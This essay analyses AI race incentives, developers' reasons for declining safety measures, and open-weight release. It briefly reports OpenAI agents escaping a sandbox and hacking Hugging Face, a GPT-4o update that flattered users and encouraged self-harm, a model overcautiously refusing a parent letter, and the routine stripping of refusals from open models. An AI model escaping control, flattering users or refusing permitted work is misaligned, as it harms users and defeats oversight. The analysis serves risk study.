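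### When safety is better but loses

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) is less encouraging about safety measures that demand little of developers. In its model, unsafe teams work *s* times faster than safe ones, but each has a probability *r* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Teams earn some income along the way and a large prize at the end, and they gradually copy whichever strategies earn more.

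When the prize is near and far larger than the other income, two comparisons settle the outcome. If two teams are both safe, each gets half the prize. If both are unsafe, they also share it, but they reach it *s* times sooner and keep it with probability 1 − *r*. Safety is therefore better for the pair when 1 > (1 − r) × s, which means

r > 1 − 1/s

Whether safety spreads depends on how each strategy does against a mixture of opponents. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one, so one half in total. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one, which makes three halves, again multiplied by *s* and by 1 − *r*. Safety comes out ahead only when

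r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe work is 1.5 times faster, the bounds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, teams choose safety out of self-interest. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they would all do better if they all developed safely, but unsafe development takes over. Below 0.33, they do better by taking the risk.

That last judgment is limited because the model counts only the teams' own gains and losses. Han and his colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster hurts the other team, and the bounds for a near prize stayed the same. Neither version counts harm to people outside the race. If a disaster could kill billions of people, safety would be better for the world at far lower values of *r*.

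A cheaper solution reduces the speed advantage of unsafe teams, so *s* falls. The formulas then give the following ranges in which safety is better for the teams but loses:

| Speed of unsafe work | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 0.50 to 0.83 | 0.50 to 0.96 |
| 1.5 times | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| 1.1 times | 0.09 to 0.70 | 0.09 to 0.92 |
| The same speed | none | none |

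Cutting unsafe teams' speed advantage from 50% to 10% lowers the upper bound for two teams from 0.78 to 0.70, so teams choose safety in a few more cases. The lower bound falls further, because safety becomes worthwhile at smaller risks, so the range between the bounds widens. The conflict between individual and shared interests disappears only when safety no longer slows teams down at all. Adding teams raises the upper bound, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that beats the rest.

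A solution that only saves money changes neither bound when the prize is near, because the prize is much larger than the expense. The saving matters if the prize is far off and teams depend on their regular income. Suppose each round of work is worth 4, safety costs 1 per round and nobody monitors the teams. A team that starts safe and then copies its opponent does better than an unsafe team when *r* is above 0.25. Halving the cost of safety lowers that threshold to 0.125.

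The two models differ on whether a small safety tax is nearly as good as none. In Han and his colleagues' model, teams are equally able, so even a 1% speed advantage wins the entire prize. In Armstrong's model, teams differ in ability, and a slight advantage seldom changes who wins. Real developers differ in money, talent and chips, which favours Armstrong's more hopeful answer, but a close race between similar companies would look more like Han's model.

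### An experiment with human players

Models like these assume that people respond to incentives in a particular way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how volunteers behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2.

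A winner who had played unsafe risked losing everything. The risk was proportional to the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 choices from the second round onwards, and 58% of those choices were unsafe.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players facing a 90% maximum risk would be more careful than those facing 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both groups, compared with 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. The result at 90% is striking because the only stable strategy at that risk, among the four simple ones the researchers analysed, is to start safe and then copy the opponent.

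The opponent's previous choice was a much better predictor. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high after the opponent had made one. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just made safe choices, each step of disadvantage raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. If anything, players who had just made an unsafe choice tended to make another when they were ahead.

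Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal. The players were members of the public competing for small sums, and their disasters harmed nobody else. Even so, matching a rival's recklessness is the behavior assumed in the models. If AI developers do the same, a non-adopter raises the total risk both through its own systems and by making adopters less careful.

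### Promises that depend on rivals

One leading developer's safety commitments now take its rivals' behaviour into account. Until early 2026, Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks set out the precautions that each level of AI capability would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pausing if it could not put them in place. Anthropic had hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that it might eventually become law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the company as saying that only some of this had worked out. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise to pause.

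Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, the company expects to maintain or improve its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. It does not promise to follow its recommendations for the industry unless other developers do too.

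An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make the same kind of argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

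Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor, so a single non-adopter near the front is enough to release Anthropic from both. The company could still choose to be careful, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but outsiders could no longer point to a commitment to delay. In the earlier example with eight adopters and two non-adopters, the total risk would rise from 13.3% to about 23% if the adopters responded by letting their own risk grow from 0.5% to 2% each.

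Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a careful developer that paused alone might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its products. Every developer in a close race could make the same argument, and then none would slow down.

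Developers who decline can also make safety more expensive for the others. Anthropic recommends that developers of highly capable models protect their weights against the strongest plausible thieves not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats. Each capable actor outside it may therefore force the others to spend more on security, adding to the expense that discouraged adoption.

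Another clause would favour a shared solution that a rival already used. If a competitor has a significantly better way to reduce the main risks, and Anthropic could implement it at similar or lower cost, the company promises a significant effort to match the result. It doesn't promise to delay development while it does so. The clause wouldn't cover a solution that cost Anthropic much more than its rival.

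In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends heavily on how developers build AI, including whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic's policy shows why willingness might not be enough for a company that expects its rivals to carry on.

### The argument from self-interest

There is a good case that worry about refusal is exaggerated. Companies do not want products that ignore instructions, deceive customers or sabotage the company's own work, so a developer that declined a reliable way to prevent this would have a worse product. On this view, which Turchin and colleagues share, developers would adopt a good solution voluntarily, as they did with RLHF.

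The race models support this view under some conditions. In Armstrong's model, two teams that know nothing about anyone's ability choose full safety whenever µ is at least twice the enmity. In Han's model, teams choose safety without regulation if the risk to themselves is high enough. Those who expect voluntary adoption can add that the models leave out much of what makes real companies careful, such as lawsuits, concern for their reputations and employees who might resign.

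A company gains from safety only through the benefits it receives itself. It would bear a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe, but might collect most of the profit from winning the AI race. The risk of being destroyed along with everyone else is a powerful deterrent only if the company thinks its own choice affects that risk. A developer that expects a careless rival to build the same system a month later may see little benefit in holding back.

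The success of RLHF is also weaker evidence than it looks. Customers quickly notice if a chatbot is rude or useless, so a company that fixes the problem earns more. They would not notice that a model was waiting for a chance to escape human control. Dung and Mai expect RLHF to fail on systems whose work people can no longer judge. A shared solution would spread most easily if the same technique fixed both kinds of problem. If preventing the hidden failures took an extra step that slowed the product without improving anything customers could see, companies would have a commercial reason to skip it.

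## Developers who decline because of what they believe

Some developers would turn down the shared solution even if it were free, took no time to adopt and didn't reduce performance. They might think that the danger is too small to matter, that open release is safer, that the safeguard does harm, or that the outcome other people fear is acceptable. No developer has yet been offered a shared solution, so the evidence is what prominent people say about today's safeguards, open models and regulation. Some of these people hold several of these beliefs, and many have a business interest in holding them.

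### The risk is small

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). His main argument, which he made in a September 2026 talk, is that large language models are very limited and offer no viable path to humanlike intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*). If he is right, the leading labs' methods cannot produce the danger the labs are guarding against.

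Recent incidents have not changed LeCun's mind. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blames the rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers test AI. A leak explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company.

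LeCun also runs his own AI developer, AMI Labs. It raised $1.03 billion to build systems that predict the consequences of their actions and make plans, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). His doubts about language models are no reason to worry less about such systems.

Better evidence should change the minds of developers who think the risk is small, since their belief is about facts. Suppose a developer would value avoiding a catastrophe at $1 trillion. If it thinks the method would eliminate a 5% risk of catastrophe, it should be willing to pay up to $50 billion. If it thinks the risk is one in 100,000, it should pay no more than $10 million, and if it thinks there is no risk, it should pay nothing. A cheaper solution therefore helps with these developers too, but it has to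 be extremely cheap or improve the product, as RLHF did.

Quite a few developers may decline shared safety solutions because of what they believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the projects were presumably far from the frontier.

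### Openness is the safer course

On July 24, 2026, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined later. Anthropic was then the only frontier lab to have declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a ban on open models.

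Much of the letter is about competition and access, but the signatories also make an argument about safety. Closed models can be stolen, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If everyone depends on a few of them, each is a single point of failure. Open models let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards, and the signatories think these models also help defenders. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

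Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, goes further in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to AI in general. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading labs to keep the powerful models they train for themselves, because no other system could then check them.

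The lawyer example works because courts have rules, judges and two sides with roughly equal tools, but it is less convincing for a weapon that is much easier to use than to defend against. Zuckerberg seems to accept that evidence could change his view on open release. Fortune (2025) notes that he had said a significant change in AI's capabilities might make open release unsafe, and in his essay he promises to change strategy on biological and chemical risks if "harmful examples emerge". But *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that a release has no "undo" function. Anyone who waits for demonstrated harm may get the evidence only after the dangerous model is on thousands of computers.

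The blogger Scott Alexander made a well-known case against this view in *Should AI Be Open?*, written in 2015 when OpenAI's founders announced that they would share their work with everyone. Sam Altman had been asked whether sharing it would empower a "Dr. Evil", and he answered that many AIs would probably work together to stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong thing to worry about, because a villain could do nothing with a superintelligence he couldn't control.

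He suggested thinking instead of a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral is faster, like the unsafe teams in the race models. The hope was that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes the designs before the safety work is complete, Dr. Amoral can download them and build the machine, so openness lets "the most careless person in the world" decide when the AI is switched on.

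Alexander's argument depends on AI improving very suddenly and being hard to control. He agreed that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress was slow and control was easy. A shared solution that took no extra time would weaken his case considerably, since Dr. Amoral would gain nothing by skipping it. The solution would not help if somebody later trained the safeguard out of the published model.

Many advocates of openness would happily use the shared solution and then publish the weights, so making it cheaper would not address the problem. A safeguard that survived release might persuade them, because they would not have to choose between openness and safety. Some also value openness for reasons beyond a calculation about risk. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* describes open-sourcing as "a deeply held professional and personal value" for many AI researchers and developers.

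### The safeguard does harm

An AI that follows its designers' wishes more reliably is also more useful to a censor or a doomsday cult. Ball and Hackemann (2026) make the point about censors in a position paper, warning in its title that the alignment community is "unintentionally building a censor's toolkit". They examine the places where developers shape a model's behaviour and find that censors can already use each of them.

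Filtering the training data can keep a model from learning about a massacre as well as a weapon, and refusal training can make it decline political questions. China's internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A company can also add hidden instructions to the start of every conversation. Elon Musk's Grok shifted towards his political views after he said he would "fix" answers he disliked, apparently because of changes to those instructions. Some of the changes also led it to praise Hitler.

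Ball and Hackemann set out the libertarian case for stopping alignment research, though they do not want it to stop. Nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous content, the argument goes, so perhaps AI companies shouldn't decide what adults may ask. On this view, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) are a kind of "freedom insurance", much like the software people use to get around internet censorship. Ball and Hackemann themselves think that criminals and terrorists could exploit models without safeguards, and that reliable alignment would be critical for artificial general intelligence.

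One could reply that governments have other ways to censor AI, such as banning foreign models. Alignment is still just as useful to a censor, though less essential with these options available. The documented cases involve chatbots withholding or slanting information, which is very different from the control problem.

Other critics object mainly to the people who would run the technique. Zuckerberg complains that most labs treat alignment as a way of "enforcing a centralized set of values". His example is a model that refused to help draft a letter to school parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. He wants agents to share their user's goals, within legal and safety limits, and says that this too requires solving alignment. He might therefore accept a shared solution that let users set the goals but reject one that built in its developers' opinions.

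In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. He still thinks it is a mistake to let a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier and which research is allowed. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay prompted by a discussion with Altman, similarly expresses doubt that centralised means can lead to a decentralised future.

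David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, makes the political version of this argument. In August 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei endorsed a central regulator for AI, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Sacks called this "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports his objections that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval, and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints. Sacks also considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". He had already accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which a company uses fear to obtain rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

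Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that some of China's AI laws are stricter than America's. The laws he mentions cover data labelling and identifying AI-generated content, so they don't show that China would hold back a powerful model for testing. The restaurant comparison is better, but AI developers, unlike restaurants, are racing to build a technology that might let whoever gets it first dominate the rest.

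Sacks objects to compulsory testing, so a developer who agreed with him could still use the shared solution voluntarily. Faster tests might partly answer his complaint about queues, which concerns delay, but his fear of centralised power would remain even if testing were instant. More evidence of danger might strengthen that fear, because a more dangerous technology gives more power to whoever controls access to it. Critics like him are more likely to respond to a different design. Ball and Hackemann recommend "verifiable alignment", which would let users check what values a model has and what information it suppresses, along with enough competition that people can choose another model.

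### The feared outcome is acceptable

A developer may agree that AI could escape human control and still accept that risk because it thinks the alternative is worse. Rendall and his colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. They compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three men are predicting how officials might reason and do not endorse the gamble.

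Zuckerberg holds a milder version of this view. He writes that falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a larger national security problem than "any specific issue we'll face in its development". He also thinks an AI directing its own goals is "not inherently harmful by itself", as long as people keep most of the power.

The enmity figure *e* from Armstrong's race model shows how much risk such a view could justify. Suppose a developer values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Suppose also that it is certain to win if it skips the safety work and certain to lose if it does the work. If it expects the rival to win safely, it will accept any risk of disaster below *e*, so at an enmity of 0.3 it would accept up to 30%. If it instead thinks the rival has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, doing the safety work is worth only 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56,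 so it would accept up to 44%.

A developer that accepts a risk of disaster only because it wants to win the race would adopt a safety solution that didn't slow it down. Evidence would also persuade it if that evidence raised its estimate of the risk above the level it will accept. Neither would persuade a developer that thought it would be fine, or even good, for AI to replace humanity.

People who worry about extinction also make trade-offs of this kind. Alexander considered whether a company might use AI to seize power and wrote, "So Google takes over the world? Fine." He would have preferred constitutional government, but he thought a company takeover was far less bad than human extinction. Some people advocate openness to prevent concentrated power, and such a takeover is close to what they fear most.

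### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even if every developer wanted the same thing and judged the evidence honestly, a harmful release could still be likely. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the member with the most favourable view of it decides for everyone else. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin released some because he thought a few would do little harm, and they became a national pest.

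In their model, each of *N* actors estimates the value of a step, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the step is in fact harmful and each actor has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead has the same form as the earlier formula for accidents:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose ten developers are each deciding whether to release the weights of a dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one releases the weights. With twenty developers, that chance rises to 88%. To bring it below 10% with ten developers, each would need an error rate of about 1%.

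The calculation assumes that all developers have the same error rate, that they err independently, that each acts on its own judgment, and that a single release is enough to do the harm. If their errors always coincided, the chance of a mistaken release would be 10% however many developers there were. The calculation also assumes that they all act for the common good. Developers with something to gain from a release would probably err towards it more often. And where developers disagree about values, as many people do over censorship or concentrated power, it may not even be clear whose judgment is mistaken.

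Bostrom and his colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies when a plan needs everyone's participation, because any one actor can spoil it. If the world were safe only when all ten developers used the shared solution, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful or useless, there would be about a 65% chance of at least one refusal.

Rendall and his colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that if one state solves the alignment problem and shares its solution, others will probably adopt it, since no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This precedent is encouraging, but governments need little persuading that an unauthorised nuclear launch would be bad. A developer who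 thinks the danger from AI is imaginary, or that the safeguard is a tool of its rivals, doesn't have the same reason to accept it.

### When caution is the mistake

Cautious developers can be wrong too, and may withhold a model that would have helped people discover drugs or repair insecure software. If a release needed everyone's approval, the most pessimistic developer would decide. Using the same 10% error rate in both directions, the rules compare as follows:

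| Rule for ten developers | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance of blocking a beneficial release |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may release | 65% | almost zero |
| One developer decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| Six or more must approve | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten must approve | almost zero | 65% |

Majority voting does so well here only because the errors are independent. It also requires outvoted developers to respect the result, and a developer determined to publish can ignore it.

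Bostrom and his colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour conformity. Much important progress came from "mavericks, dissidents, and visionaries" whom their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds examples such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that societies already punish dissent so heavily that another rule against it would only slow progress. Bostrom and his colleagues respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

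Wrongly withholding a model is easier to correct than wrongly publishing it, because a developer can publish a model later but can't take it back once it is out. Some people may still die during the delay for want of a treatment the model could have helped to find. Being unable to undo a release is a reason to wait when the possible harm is catastrophic, but not for the many models whose worst plausible misuse is minor.

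Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that actors who can't consult one another ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour. The only developer to consider a release safe should suspect that it has missed something the others noticed, and require a wider margin of benefit before going ahead. By the same reasoning, the only developer to reject a safety method should ask why everyone else accepted it.

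## What happens to safeguards when weights are published

When a developer publishes a model's weights, only the safeguards stored in the weights go with them. Filters outside the model, account checks and the staff who watch for misuse stay with the developer.

### What survives the download

The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, control access to the model or withdraw it. The developer also can't correct mistakes in copies that others have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. If testers had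 found the same fault in the open-weight gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published a better version, but anyone who had the old one could have kept using it. A shared safety solution would have the same problem in open-weight models, because its first version would probably have flaws and a correction would reach only the copies whose owners chose to install it.

A downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but users can remove them. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that hardening them can therefore at best make removal laborious.

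Some open models rarely refuse dangerous requests even before anyone removes their safeguards. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it hacking and biology tasks with possible dangerous uses, and it refused none of them. When AISI tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, safeguards barely hindered the testing.

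### Why refusals come off so easily

Refusal training is part of the thin "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues described. The knowledge beneath it comes mostly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict trillions of fragments of text. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, and much of what a poisoner would want to know is also useful to a toxicologist.

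Undoing the refusals therefore takes much less work than developing the model did. Someone who wants to do it only has to change the model's tendency to refuse, not teach it chemistry. Pretraining a comparable model without refusals would take an AI laboratory's data and computing power.

A solution to the control problem might fare better than refusals. People who remove refusals want a model that obeys them, and few would deliberately remove something that stopped the model from acting against its owner. But users could damage it by accident. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes brought out harmful behaviour. Users would also have a reason to remove the solution if it slowed the model or made it refuse some orders.

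### How many altered models there are

In 2024, Hugging Face listed about 600 models whose refusals had been removed by one popular method. By May 2026 it listed more than 6,000, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Removing refusals used to take an expert, but software now automates it.

*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times investigation that appeared in The Irish Times the same month, reported that people had used a single program to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Both figures come from the program's creator. In its own test, the Financial Times stripped the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Google called the problem "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates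 its open models rigorously before launch.

These numbers measure availability better than harm. Many altered models are presumably variants of the same few originals, and many downloads may be repeats. Some uses are legitimate, such as security research and simulating attacks for the police. WXXI News also mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives, but such evidence is anecdotal because the developers can't see what people ask. In January 2026, researchers scanning servers that run open models found hundreds of cases in which someone had removed the guardrails (Vicens, *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*).

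Removing refusals tends to be harder and less reliable on larger models. It can also make a model worse at other things or change its behaviour in unintended ways. Researchers have nevertheless done it experimentally on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. There is little public evidence on whether the newest and largest releases are more resistant. Damage to a model's abilities would offer some protection, but OpenAI's experiment on its own model suggests that this may only work against amateurs.

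### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open models had usually tested them for safety with the refusals still in place. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it considerably further.

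The team first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They did not release the results of this training.

They compared the altered models with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two performed about equally well. In hacking, the additional training barely helped. The altered model scored below o3, and neither could complete any of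 the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from problems such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach, and had little to do with security knowledge.

The altered gpt-oss was generally better at biology than other open-weight models, but not by much. It scored three to five points higher on SecureBio's tests than a version of DeepSeek R1 that could browse the web. On most of the internal tests, at least one existing open model did about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release.

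This comparison is the basis of an argument from marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available to everyone but would not advance them substantially, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. The version of their paper that appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes the net new harm from the release as limited.

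OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was more demanding than those developers usually run. It also leaned towards caution, because OpenAI gave its own model extra training but tested its rivals' models as they were, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. On the other hand, an attacker might get further with better tools or by restoring material that OpenAI had left out of the training data. The company had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before pretraining, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without the cut. OpenAI was also judging its own product, using scores that the researchers call noisy.

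### A baseline that keeps rising

The argument from marginal risk is sound for a single release. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one protects nobody. But the argument becomes a problem when every developer uses it, because each release adds to the models that the next developer compares its own with.

Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and a model that scored 60 would let a novice do serious harm. Developers agree to publish a model only if it scores no more than four points above the best one already available. The fifth release can reach 60 without anybody breaking the rule. If the danger level is *D* points above today's baseline and each release may add *m* points, models can reach it in *D*/*m* releases. A stricter limit on each step delays reaching that level but doesn't prevent it. Wallace and colleagues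 warn about such a sequence themselves, and recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

A developer might answer that somebody else would have released a similar model anyway. It is then more informative to measure the added risk in time. If a rival would have published an equally capable model two months later, the release gives the world two months less to prepare. That may be a small loss. But the rival may be relying on the same excuse, and might have held back if nobody had gone first.

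The effect of a developer's limits on publishing weights also depends on which models it counts as the baseline. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, the policy would allow Moonshot to publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed system, even though people can use the closed system only through its developer's filters and monitoring. Moonshot took precautions by removing hacking material from the training data, and the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. It still did better than its predecessor, which was already available to download.

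The alternative is an absolute limit, a level of danger above which a developer won't publish a model, regardless of what others have released. Meta has such a limit, according to a person close to the company quoted in the Financial Times, and does not release models it thinks pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. Most open models would fall well below such a limit. Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. But the unilateralist's curse applies here too, because one capable developer can defeat the limit's purpose by ignoring it.

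### How far behind open models are

The release lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in an open-weight one. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to seven months.

Some of these measurements cover general ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a different index. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, looked at how long a task the models can complete, as described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Other measurements cover only hacking. They include AISI's tests, a Lyptus Research study covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, and later work from Epoch summarised in Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The US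 government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured both kinds of ability for one model in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Source | Open models and period | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder (Lyptus) | Open models, spring 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open model each day, January to May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 by a stricter test |
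| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Tom's Hardware (Mozilla) | Open models, to September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General | 2 at release, 3 by December |

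Part of the difference is statistical. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag measured this way is four months. It rises to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's.

The lag between closed and open models also depends on when it is measured. On November 4, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days after a closed model had first reached the same score. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured on the day of a major open-weight release will therefore be shorter than an average over several months.

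The lag behind the frontier varies with the kind of ability, but not in a consistent direction. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. The lag Epoch later reported for GLM-5.3 in hacking is longer than Epoch's general average, although some of the scores behind it come from only a few tests. AISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on short, specific hacking tasks and by nearly seven on a long simulated attack.

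Most of these figures probably understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and Epoch considers it plausible that their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that every benchmark is a product of its era, so in comparisons over several years a single fixed set can't measure all models fairly.

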